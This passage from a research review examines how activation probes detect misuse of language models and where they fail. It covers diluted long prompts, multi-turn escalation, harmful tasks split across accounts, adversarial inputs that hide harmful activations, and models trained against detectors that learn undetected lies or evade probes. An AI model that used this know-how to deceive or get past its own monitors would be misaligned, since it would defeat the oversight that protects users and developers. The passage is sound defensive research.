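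Training on long texts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe did almost as well without any long training texts. Its weighted error across all the test sets was 2.64%, against 2.38% for the attention-weighted probe trained on long texts, and these estimates are uncertain enough that the difference may mean little.

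Rules based on the maximum have the opposite weakness. They almost never miss a request in a long text, but a long harmless text gives them many more chances to go wrong. If each token independently has a probability $\varepsilon$ of scoring above the threshold by accident, the probability of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the chance of a false positive is 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a threshold that works well on short prompts could produce a false-positive rate of 82% on long ones. A rolling window, as in the earlier example, guards against false positives from stray tokens.

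The selected probe missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones. This does not mean that surrounding code makes a request easier to detect, because the two test sets contained different requests and a long text has more windows that might score highly by chance. Keeping each harmful request in one piece also made the test easier. If the five harmful tokens in the earlier example were at least ten tokens apart, no ten-token window would average more than −0.5, and the rolling rule would miss the text, although the maximum would still catch it.

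### Intent that emerges over several turns

A conversation can be hard to judge even when it is too short for dilution to matter. Kramár and colleagues generated conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about computer security and become explicitly malicious after several turns. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them, about three times its miss rate on short attacks, and the linear probe that takes the mean missed 63.32%. The training data included conversations of this kind, though not the long prompts, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't fully explain the misses.

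The decisive message may mean little by itself. In the example of a model that must not discuss baking, a conversation about yeast might end with "And how long should it stay in the oven?" The model's activations for those words can reflect the earlier turns, but the probe must have learned to recognize this. The harmless conversations used in training may not have taught it much, since the researchers made them by joining single-turn exchanges.

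Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed only 13.51% of the malicious conversations, but it also flagged 19.67% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11.48% for the selected probe. The false-positive rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had only 61 harmless conversations. The gap would then be five conversations, which is weak evidence that Gemini raises more false alarms than the probe.

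A probe could instead measure how the model's activations change from turn to turn. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, recorded the activation vector $v_t$ at the last token of each user turn, with the whole conversation so far as input. The main quantity is the total distance that these vectors have travelled,

$$C_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} \lVert v_i - v_{i-1} \rVert .$$

The other four numbers measure the size of the latest step, the change in step size, the average step so far and the similarity in direction between the last two vectors. A classifier made of 300 small decision trees uses these five numbers and $v_t$ to estimate the probability of an attack at each turn. The detector flags the conversation if any estimate exceeds 0.5.

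An attacker who first builds trust, then changes direction and finally escalates is expected to move the model through more distinct states than an ordinary user does. Proceeding in small steps doesn't remove this signal, because the total distance between successive vectors cannot be less than the straight-line distance from the first to the last. But the total also grows in harmless conversations and never falls, so a long, wandering conversation can look suspicious.

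Kulkarni had a language model write most of the attacks and label each turn as benign, pivoting (steering towards harm without yet asking for it) or adversarial. On Gemma 3 27B, adding the five numbers raised detection of these synthetic attacks from 76.2% to 93.8%, with 3.5% of harmless conversations flagged. The final detectors were also trained on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot logs, and attacks from a benchmark called SafeDialBench. On a mixed test set, Qwen2.5-32B gave the best result, 89.4% detection at a false-positive rate of 2.4%, though results varied by source.

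| Test conversations | Attacks | Harmless | Attacks detected | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 597 | 200 | 95.5% | 2.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 166 | 634 | 55.3% | 5.4% |
| SafeDialBench | 200 | 0 | 100% | – |

The overall detection rate is high mainly because only 166 of the 963 attacks came from real users. Kulkarni reports detection rates of 47% to 71% on real conversations. The false-positive rates in the table imply about 38 false alarms among 834 harmless conversations, or 4.6%, nearly twice the reported 2.4%.

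The perfect score on SafeDialBench may be misleading too. When Kulkarni left that benchmark out of the training data, detection on it fell to 0%. Leaving out the real conversations made the detector flag all of them, harmful or not. SafeDialBench contains only attacks, so a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising its style. This shortcut was also available to Fomin's probes.

The real conversations don't test hidden intent very well either. Their labels come from an OpenAI moderation tool that judges each message separately, so a conversation counts as an attack only if the tool flagged at least one message. The first such message typically came about a quarter of the way through, compared with four fifths in the synthetic attacks. A slow attack in which no single message looked harmful would be labeled harmless.

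Labelling each turn separately seems to matter a great deal. When Kulkarni gave every turn the label of its whole conversation, the false-positive rate on synthetic data rose from at most 2% to between 50% and 59%, probably because, as described earlier, attacks and harmless conversations often have similar openings. But the change also reduced the number of labels from three to two, so the comparison does not show whether the pivoting label is needed or whether accurate harmful and harmless labels for each turn would be enough.

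Pivoting labels make it possible to measure early warnings. The detectors flagged 22% to 26% of the synthetic attacks before the first openly harmful turn. In another set with about seven pivoting turns instead of two, they flagged 66% to 83% that early. Some of this improvement may come from the detectors having more turns in which to raise an alarm. On real conversations with more than twenty turns, detection was only 31% to 42%, possibly because long harmless conversations also cover a lot of distance.

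Kulkarni tested robustness by altering recorded activations rather than by having an attacker write messages. The test moved each adversarial turn's vector part of the way back towards the previous turn's, as though the attack had disturbed the model less. Detection stayed at 88% to 89% when this removed 30% of the movement between turns, and fell below half only when it removed 80% to 90%. It is an open question whether any wording could produce such activations, and whether the model would still give a harmful answer. Kulkarni acknowledges that the test leaves out attackers who write with the probe in mind.

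### Separate requests that are each harmless

Suppose the user who wants a forbidden bread recipe asks about flour, fermentation and oven heat, each in a new conversation. Other people ask the same questions for permitted reasons. The model's activations depend on the text it receives, so the same question in a new conversation produces the same activations and the same probe score, whoever sends it. Any threshold that flags this user's question also flags everyone else who asks it. On such requests, the best possible AUROC is 0.5.

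Better probes, more training data or access to every layer would not change this. The argument for reading activations against ciphers was that a model must recover a request's meaning before answering. Here the model can answer each question fully without knowing what it is for, and the user combines the answers afterwards. A detector can do better than chance only if harmless users rarely ask the individual questions or if something connects the questions.

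To see what connecting requests can achieve, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the requests from one user. The odds that the user is an attacker, $O_n$, follow from the odds before any request, $O_0$:

$$\log O_n = \log O_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\ \text{attacker})}{p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\ \text{harmless user})}.$$

If an attacker is twice as likely as a harmless user to send each request, regardless of earlier requests, ten requests multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by 1,024. If one in 10,000 users is an attacker, that raises the probability to about 9%. If the ten requests are split evenly across five accounts that the monitor cannot link, the odds for each account rise only fourfold, to about four in 10,000.

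In that example, a company could keep a probe's score for each request, discard the text and add up the scores. But this does not work when each request alone is just as common among harmless users, because then neither the separate scores nor their sum is informative. Few harmless users may ask all three baking questions, so the monitor has to consider the requests together to detect the harm.

A probe could in principle help detect harm spread across separate requests if a model processed all of a user's recent requests as one text, because the model might then represent their joint purpose. But processing the old requests again would use up much of the compute that the probe saves. A long history would also bring back the problem of dilution.

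*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats this as a separate threat from direct harm, in which a single message achieves a harmful aim on its own. It notes that an attacker, or an AI agent working for one, can spread the pieces over many messages and send them to different tools and agents, so that none of them has the broader context. Its harder test set places an unrelated harmless request between each piece and the next. If a monitor averaged its scores over recent requests, these additions would halve the evidence, much as taking the mean dilutes it in a long text. Adding up the evidence, as in the formula above, would work better, because an unrelated question that anybody might ask adds almost nothing to the sum.

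In this benchmark, an agent working through the pieces often commits lesser harms, such as obtaining login credentials, several steps before it completes the attack. One of the benchmark's measures credits a monitor for flagging any of the pieces, even one the agent then refuses. A high score on that measure shows that the monitor noticed the attempt, but not that it did so in time to prevent harm.

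### Linking requests and keeping data private

An AI provider has to store requests to connect them, and many companies do not want theirs stored. Under the older version of zero data retention that Anthropic describes in *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after returning the response. Its safety systems can screen each request as it arrives but cannot compare it with earlier ones.

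Anthropic ended this arrangement for most users of its most capable models in June 2026 and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives repeated jailbreak attempts as one reason, since an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Another reason is espionage and extortion campaigns, because a classifier may detect the pattern only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, for example when an automated system flags a conversation, and each access leaves a record that the reviewers cannot alter.

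These protections did not satisfy many customers in regulated industries. Some have rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and letting another company hold their data can mean notifying all their clients and changing contracts. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic opened the system to eligible organisations as a public beta on November 23, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

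With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, prompts and responses stay in cloud storage that the customer controls and can encrypt with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer's security staff then examine the flagged conversations and report back to Anthropic. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

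Pogorelec describes the system's intended target as cases like an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that judged each session separately could easily miss the connection between them. But Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or window length, so it is hard to tell how much the system improves on separate checks. The announcement also doesn't mention activations. A system that works from stored prompts and responses more likely reads the text, because reading activations would require storing them too or running the model again.

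The design moves part of the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to keep a searchable record of what employees ask, including everything unrelated to misuse, and an automated system still has to read it. A longer window would catch slower attacks but require keeping more of this material. Customers pay for the storage and have to staff the queue of alerts, as Help Net Security points out in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. That queue could be long if serious misuse is as rare as in the earlier calculation of precision.

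Alerting the customer makes sense when an intruder has stolen an employee's credentials or an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, because the customer is then a victim and wants to know. It protects much less against a customer that is itself the attacker, because that customer would be reviewing alerts about its own activity. Restricting the system to eligible organisations presumably reduces this risk.

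OpenAI has been testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it under keys the customer controls. But each company can monitor only the use of its own models. If an attacker sends some of the pieces to Claude and the rest to ChatGPT, neither company can link all the requests.

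## Why different activations can carry the same harmful behaviour

When a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, a probe fails because the model never represents the harmful purpose. A more troubling possibility is that the model receives the whole request, represents its harmful purpose and gives a harmful answer while its activations stay on the harmless side of the probe's threshold. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) calls these "obfuscated activations".

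Whether a harmful answer can escape a detector depends partly on where in the space of possible activations it can come from. If harmful answers can come from only one region, a detector that covers this region will catch them all. If many regions lead to the same answer, a detector trained on examples from some of them can miss the answer when it comes from another.

### A toy model

Suppose a model's activation has only two coordinates, and the model behaves harmfully whenever they add up to at least 2. One detector flags the first coordinate if it is 1 or more, and another does the same for the second. Two numbers below 1 add up to less than 2, so at least one detector flags every harmful case.

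Now add a third coordinate and a third detector. The activation (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) adds up to 2.1, so the model behaves harmfully, but none of the detectors flags it. The problem grows with the number of coordinates. If $d$ coordinates can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where no detector flags them, the share of these activations that produce the behaviour is

$$1-\frac{2^d-d}{d!}.$$

This is 0% for two coordinates, 16.7% for three and 99.97% for ten. Real activations are not spread evenly like this, so the figures show only the direction of the effect.

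Lower thresholds would catch more harmful cases, but they would also flag harmless ones. To catch every harmful case, each detector would have to flag its coordinate at $2/d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With three coordinates, the detectors would then flag the harmless activation (0.8, 0, 0). With 8,192 coordinates, as in Llama-3.3-70B, the threshold would be about 0.0002, and almost any text would exceed it in at least one coordinate.

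A detector that reads the sum has neither problem. It flags an activation exactly when the model behaves harmfully, so an attacker cannot evade it without losing the behaviour. But ordinary test data might not show that this detector is better. If every harmful example has one coordinate at 2 and the rest at 0, and every harmless example has all its coordinates near 0, both kinds of detector get a perfect score. A detector's output can therefore correlate with harm even if the detector doesn't read what the behaviour depends on, and only unusual examples can expose this.

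The same reasoning applies to a linear probe. Suppose the behaviour occurs when $m \cdot h$ is large enough, where $h$ is the activation, and the probe's score is $w \cdot h$, where $w$ has length 1. Changing $h$ at right angles to $m$ does not affect the behaviour. If $w$ and $m$ point in the same direction, such a change does not affect the score either. If there is an angle $\theta$ between them, the smallest change that lowers the score by $g$ and leaves the behaviour alone has length

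$$\frac{g}{\sin\theta}.$$

The change needed is $1.05g$ at 73° and $11.5g$ at 5°. An attacker can therefore still evade a probe that reads nearly the right direction, but only with a much larger change.

However, language models are nonlinear, and their users can influence activations only through text. An attacker therefore cannot use an activation that would evade a detector unless some text produces it.

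### Two harm directions in the same layer

In real models, the harm direction a researcher finds depends on how they read the activations. Llorente-Saguer computed two directions in each of four instruction-tuned models, one from the last token and one from the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens. In the same layer, the two directions were about 73° apart on average, so they have only a little in common. The cosine of that angle is 0.29, compared with 1 for identical directions and typically about 0.03 for two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Yet both directions detect harm well, even when applied to the other reading, with mean AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.940.

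Llorente-Saguer also removed a direction from the activations by subtracting each activation's component along it, then fitted a new probe to what was left.

| Direction removed | What the new probe reads | Mean AUROC of the new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-value direction | Highest values | 0.598 |
| Last-token direction | Last token | 0.780 |
| Last-token direction | Highest values | Within 0.020 of its earlier level in every model |

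Llorente-Saguer concludes from the first two rows that, for a given way of reading the activations, the harm signal is concentrated along one direction. But the method makes a large fall likely even if the signal is more spread out. The removed direction is the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation, so removing it makes the two averages identical in the training data and leaves a linear probe little to use. Suppose harm raises each of two coordinates by 1. The difference of averages is (1, 1), and removing it leaves only the difference between the coordinates, which is zero on average for both classes. The signal disappears even though either coordinate alone would have been enough to detect harm.

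The third row does not have this problem and is more directly relevant to evasion. After a direction that detected harm almost perfectly was removed, another probe could still detect harm about as well as before. The two probes may still be reading one underlying feature in different ways. Llorente-Saguer says the measurements cannot determine whether they are. Taking the highest values also combines entries from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed at any single token, which may account for part of the angle.

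Ordinary training can also change the harm direction. In Gemma-3, instruction tuning rotated it by 73°. On the tuned model, a probe fitted to the base model caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, while a probe fitted to the tuned model caught 75.1%. In the other three model families, the rotation was 17° to 39°, and the base-model probes lost much less performance.

These experiments concern what a probe can detect, while *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for directions that change what the model does. In Gemma 2 2B, it found several directions that each influence refusal, and removing one barely affected how the model represented another. Each further direction had a weaker effect, either because the model has a limited number of them or because they become harder to find. Finding several directions makes it less likely that a behaviour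 must depend on a single one, although refusing is different from producing harmful content.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A detector that reads the equivalent of the toy model's sum would be much harder to evade, but training a probe to predict a label does not ensure that the probe reads anything the model uses.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features the probe relied on were not among those that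 mattered most for the answer.

The researchers then removed features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The features that ranked highly only for the probe had the larger effect on the probe's score. An attacker would need this kind of separation, where the score moves while the answer mostly stays the same. The difference in changed answers was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half.

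Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found a much sharper separation in a harmless task, calculating the number of days between two dates. A probe on Gemma 2 2B could read the dates from the activations almost perfectly. Removing the directions it read lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, while removing four other directions lowered it from 42% to zero. The angle between the two sets was about 88°, as expected for random directions. Editing the activations directly could shift the model's internal calculation by 71 days while the probe's error stayed below six days.

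Fadnavis and colleagues argue that this undermines proposals to use probes as safety monitors.

The result may not apply to harm detectors, because the probe read the dates in the question, whereas the researchers chose the other directions for their effect on calculating a duration. These are different quantities, so a large angle between them is not very surprising. A similar probe could even read dates from another model, Pythia 1.4B, before that model was trained, so some of what a probe reads may simply be the input. The study does show that near-perfect accuracy is not evidence that a probe has found what the model uses.

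Some evidence suggests that detectors built on causal features would be more robust. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct in tasks such as retrieving knowledge and following instructions. On unfamiliar kinds of input, features with a causal role in the model's behaviour predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their role. The study did not test harm detection or resistance to attackers.

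To resist evasion, a detector has to read something that the harmful answer requires, not just something that affects whether the model gives that answer. The model's decision to refuse affects whether it answers harmfully, but a successful jailbreak works by changing that decision. Mishra and colleagues found that the harm signal just before the answer, which partly reflects this decision, caught 44% of reworded harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. Part of the gain came from replies that refused or hedged in words the researchers' automatic check did not recognise.

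It is unclear whether harmful answers share any such requirement. Explaining a chemical synthesis and writing malware draw on different knowledge, and both draw on knowledge that legitimate work also needs. A detector that read this knowledge directly would be hard to evade but would flag many chemists and programmers.

### Inputs designed to evade a probe

Bailey and colleagues tested whether obfuscated activations exist in practice, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Ordinary jailbreaks did not reliably produce such activations. For the median type of jailbreak, the better probes still had a recall above 90% at a 1% false positive rate. But inputs optimised against a probe could cut its recall from 100% to 0% while the model still complied with about 90% of the harmful requests.

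Over 70 rounds, retraining the probe on past attacks did not stop new ones from succeeding. The probe was flexible enough to learn the earlier attacks, since it caught all of them after each retraining. We would expect new attacks to keep succeeding if harmful behaviour can come from many regions of activation space. Bailey and colleagues could not rule out that much longer retraining would eventually leave no attacks that work.

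Evading probes also has limits. On a harder task, writing database queries in SQL, evading the probes made the model less accurate, and the loss grew as the probes covered more layers. The later conference version, Bailey et al. (2026), calls this loss an "obfuscation tax" and adds that some probe designs are more robust than others. In a separate test, the researchers could not make the activations differ from normal ones as much as an unrelated text's activations do without making the output mostly incoherent.

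This loss of accuracy could matter a good deal for defence. An attacker who wants simple instructions may lose little by hiding from the detector, but one who needs a long piece of working code could end up with something useless. However, the SQL test used a model with only about two billion parameters, and a more capable model might still be accurate enough after the same loss.

The strongest results required access that few attackers have, because the attacker needed the model's weights and the ability to give it numerical inputs that do not correspond to any text. Attacks using ordinary text still required the probe's scores and the model's output probabilities. They made the model comply less often, did not fully evade probes that read the answer, and were tested on only 20 requests. Bailey and colleagues did not test an attacker who learns only whether the detector blocked a request.

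### Reading the answer as well as the request

An attacker who evades a probe that reads the request may still find it hard to evade one that reads the answer, because the model has to produce harmful text. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a probe that reads the activations at the first few tokens of the answer and stops the model if they look harmful. The paper's first version, in June, reported that on Llama-3.1-8B the probe caught all attacks that delayed the harmful part of the answer, but only 65% of variants selected for low probe scores. In November, Mitra announced that errors in the evaluation code meant the paper's empirical results were not supported, so neither figure is evidence for or against the design.

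The paper's theoretical argument, which does not depend on those experiments, concerns defences that intervene only when a single layer's activations fall outside a region typical of harmless text. Such a defence cannot respond to an attack whose activations lie inside that region, whether it checks the request or every token of the answer. In the toy model, if the harmless region contains every point with all coordinates below 1, an attack at (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) lies inside it. The argument is almost true by definition, and it does not establish whether a real attack can reach the region and still produce a harmful answer. Bailey and colleagues found that some can, at least when the attacker has access to the weights.

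### Comparison with text classifiers

By contrast, a 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, reported that activation monitors were more robust to adversarial pressure than text classifiers at every level of access, and about as accurate on ordinary inputs.

This is compatible with a recall of 0% under the strongest attacks, because the workshop paper compares two kinds of detector and does not claim that either is secure. Probes could plausibly have an advantage because they read the protected model's own activations, so a change that hides the harm from the probe may also interfere with the model's answer. A text classifier is usually a separate model, so an attacker can look for wording that the classifier misreads but the protected model understands, such as some encodings.

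However, the studies of reworded requests discussed earlier do not show a consistent advantage. None of them optimised its inputs against the detectors, so they do not refute the claim about adversarial pressure. But they suggest that any advantage is too small or too specific to rely on when an attacker only rewords a request.

### What these results mean for a closed service

A company that serves its own model normally keeps the weights, the probe and its scores private. An attacker learns only whether the service blocked a request, and each failure leaves a record. If a detector independently catches 95% of attempts, an attacker should expect about 19 flagged attempts before the first one passes, and that one may not get a useful answer. A company that monitors repeated flags has a fair chance of noticing the attack. If the detector catches only 50% of attempts, the attacker should expect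 one flagged attempt before the first one passes.

For many closed services, then, indirect requests are a more pressing problem than optimised attacks. The probes in Karne's study missed more than half of the indirect requests, even though no attacker had studied the detector. Someone who can get past a probe by wording a request politely doesn't need to search for unusual activations.

Score access falls between these cases. A service might reveal scores by accident, or an attacker might infer something about them from which requests the service blocks. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) tried a similar attack on McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes conversations. An ordinary language model wrote inputs and received feedback after each round. The method needs no training or access to weights, so a company can use it to look for weaknesses in its own probe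 before an attacker does.

Results that assume access to the model's weights are most relevant to services that run open models. An attacker can download the same model and train a substitute probe, and 100 examples of each class may be enough. The substitute doesn't have to be an exact copy, because Bailey and colleagues found that inputs designed to evade one detector often evaded others on the same model. Detectors with a secret key are meant to make this attack harder by keeping part of the detector hidden. An attacker on a fully closed service would have to design inputs on a different model, and it is less clear how well those would carry over.

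Weight access is also normal when the model's own training creates the pressure to evade a detector. Training can change the weights directly, so it does not have to find a text that produces activations the detector misses.

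## What happens when a model is trained against its detector

A developer can accidentally weaken its own detector if training rewards the model when the detector doesn't flag anything.

### How a detector becomes a training signal

The most direct way to train a model against its detector is to penalise the model whenever the detector flags its answer. A less obvious way arises in preference learning, where reviewers compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they choose. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, point out that showing these reviewers a probe's alarm is enough to make the probe part of training, because the alarm affects their choices. Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, mention another less obvious way, in which a developer collects problematic samples found in deployment and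 uses them to retrain the model.

Retraining a model on flagged samples corrects only the kinds of harmful answers the detector can catch. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers a month, 800 worded directly and 200 indirectly. If the detector catches 90% of the direct answers and 20% of the indirect ones, it flags 720 direct answers and 40 indirect ones, 760 in all.

The developer now trains the model to refuse in the flagged cases, nearly all of which are direct. If the direct answers disappear and the indirect ones remain, harmful answers fall by 80%, but alarms fall by 95%, from 760 to 40. If the model instead gives all 1,000 answers in the indirect style, alarms still fall by 74%, to 200, although the number of harmful answers hasn't changed. A developer who counted only alarms would think the model had improved a great deal in both cases.

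### Telling the outcomes apart

When a detector stops flagging harm after a model is trained against it, the model may have stopped the harmful behaviour. It may instead have changed what it writes so that the detector misses the harm, or changed its activations while writing the same text. A model can also do a mixture of these.

To find out whether the behaviour has stopped, somebody has to judge the model's answers without relying on the detector. If the answers are still harmful, the developer can run the same text through the old and new models. Let $S(\theta, x)$ be the probe's average score when a model with weights $\theta$ processes the texts $x$. Before training, the model has weights $\theta_0$ and writes the answers $x_0$. After training, it has weights $\theta_1$ and writes $x_1$. The total change in score then splits into two parts:

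$$S(\theta_1,x_1)-S(\theta_0,x_0)=\underbrace{S(\theta_0,x_1)-S(\theta_0,x_0)}_{\text{different text}}+\underbrace{S(\theta_1,x_1)-S(\theta_0,x_1)}_{\text{different activations}}.$$

Suppose the detector's average score on harmful answers falls from 5 to 1 during training. If the new answers score 4 when the old model processes them, the new wording accounts for one point of the fall, and the trained model's different activations on the same text account for the other three.

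| Outcome | Independent judge finds | New answers in the old model | New answers in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops the behaviour | No harm | Low score | Low score |
| Model changes what it writes | Harm | Low score | Low score |
| Model changes its activations | Harm | High score | Low score |

But a change in activations does not prove hiding, because ordinary training can also cause one. Instruction tuning without a probe rotated the harm direction in one of Llorente-Saguer's models by 73°. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models in which the probes' mean AUROC on unfamiliar domains fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never optimised against the probes. To distinguish hiding from drift, a developer needs a comparison model that received the same training without the detector.

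Another test is to fit a fresh probe to the new model. If it works, the activations still carry the signal, but in a place the old probe didn't read. The result depends on the examples used to fit the probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes fitted only to examples in which the model complied had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, which means they ranked true and false almost perfectly in reverse. Probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples had an AUROC of 1.000, even for a model that had learned to deceive through rewards and answered falsely in every trial of one kind. A developer with only compliant examples would have wrongly concluded that the signal was gone.

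### When training with a detector produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave tested whether training with a probe makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the probe. Their experiment concerns lies, not harmful requests, but the incentives are similar. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and according to an internal log, the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

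The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, which they assumed had reliable labels. For the rest, they simulated two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers tend to prefer a lie to the truth when they don't know it is a lie, while expensive reviewers prefer the truth. Answers that the probe flags as suspicious go to the expensive reviewers. This can save money, but cheap reviewers tend to prefer a lie that the probe misses to an honest answer.

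The outcome depended heavily on the probe's recall and on how the model learned. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

| How the model learned | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| By trying out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| By trying out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| From fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

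The change was abrupt for models that learned from their own answers. They lied more than 85% of the time once the probe's recall dropped below roughly 70% to 75%. Models that learned from fixed pairs lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall. Trying several answers to the same question gives a model direct feedback on which ones score well, so it can discover the kind of lie that gets past the probe. It has much less opportunity to do this when it sees only one fixed pair per question, and it seems mainly to learn how often the labels favour lies overall.

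The high rates of lying make sense only if the models had found lies that the probe tends to miss. With the values that Cundy and Gleave assigned to the outcomes, a model that lied indiscriminately, hoping not to be caught, would do worse than an honest one whenever the probe caught more than about a third of lies. Yet the models lied nearly all the time even when it caught well over half. Cundy and Gleave did find that these models evaded the training probe with very high probability.

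This evasion came entirely from the wording, because Cundy and Gleave always scored answers using the original model's activations. The trained model could not lower its score by changing its own. They also found that the probe relied partly on the syntax of an answer. The experiment therefore separates honesty from changed wording quite cleanly. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a lie, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The experiment does not test whether the models would have learned to alter their activations if those had been scored instead.

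Many of the lies that passed still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. The threshold also matters during training. The probe's recall was about 68% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. A company that sets a high threshold to avoid bothering users, and then trains with that same threshold, could therefore land on the wrong side of the abrupt change.

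Keeping the model close to an honest reference model also helped. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying towards zero. With a weak penalty, the model produced mostly undetected lies, in increasingly stilted and repetitive language. The penalty made much less difference when the probe caught about 90% of lies.

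It is unclear how far these results carry over to the largest models. The experiment used one dataset and models of one to eight billion parameters, all of which had already received some training in honesty. Size had no clear effect within that range. With a more accurate reward model, the trained models generally lied more, presumably because successful lies were easier to pick out during training. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn such lies from fewer examples, and they observe that developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak penalties for moving away from the reference model. However, lie detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, which would push towards honesty.

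### Stress tests of the detectors

Two studies deliberately trained models to evade detectors, to test which detectors would still work. Gupta and Jenner used reinforcement learning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Afterwards, probes that averaged token scores missed 59% to 82% of harmful answers. Maximum and attention-weighted probes missed only 1% to 6%, except in one run where the model's answers became useless. The activations differed even when the original and retrained models processed identical text, so changed wording did not fully explain the evasion.

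The difference between the aggregation rules is plausible, since a maximum stays high if even one token still scores high. But the same property made maximum-based probes flag many long harmless texts in the Gemini study, so robustness to training may come with too many false alarms. The evidence for attention-weighted probes is also weaker than it looks. On one of the three models, the probe caught 99% of the answers, but those answers had also become useless, so that run is little evidence of whether the model could have evaded the probe while remaining harmful.

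McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Chameleons* that models trained to evade probes for harmless concepts could also evade deception and harm probes they had never encountered, when a cue named the property to hide. The original models showed no such ability. Attention-weighted probes and combinations of probes from several layers reduced the evasion but did not eliminate it. The study shows that models can learn a general skill of evading probes, but leaves open whether they would acquire it in ordinary training.

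In both studies, fresh probes fitted to the finished model also lost much of their recall, but the researchers fitted these probes without examples of the model's activations while it was evading. Given the results in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes fitted to such examples might have done much better. However, a developer who does not know that the evasion is happening would first have to find the examples by some other means.

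### Training that keeps activations readable

Training can also make a model's harmful behavior easier to detect. Bailey and colleagues found that retraining the detector on past attacks did not stop new ones. They also tried training the model while keeping the detector fixed. Their method, obfuscated adversarial training, repeatedly searches for inputs that make the model behave harmfully without triggering the detector, then adjusts the model so that its activations on those inputs do trigger it. This made evasion harder for an attacker, but not impossible.

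A 2026 case study examined what such training changes inside two small Llama-3.2 models, with one and three billion parameters. The training kept each model's original weights fixed and learned a small set of additional ones. Where these additional weights add to the vectors passed between layers, their main output direction was close to the probes' harm direction. The cosine between the two was 0.59 to 0.66 in the smaller model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the larger, where 1 means identical directions. The additional weights therefore seem able to raise the harm score.

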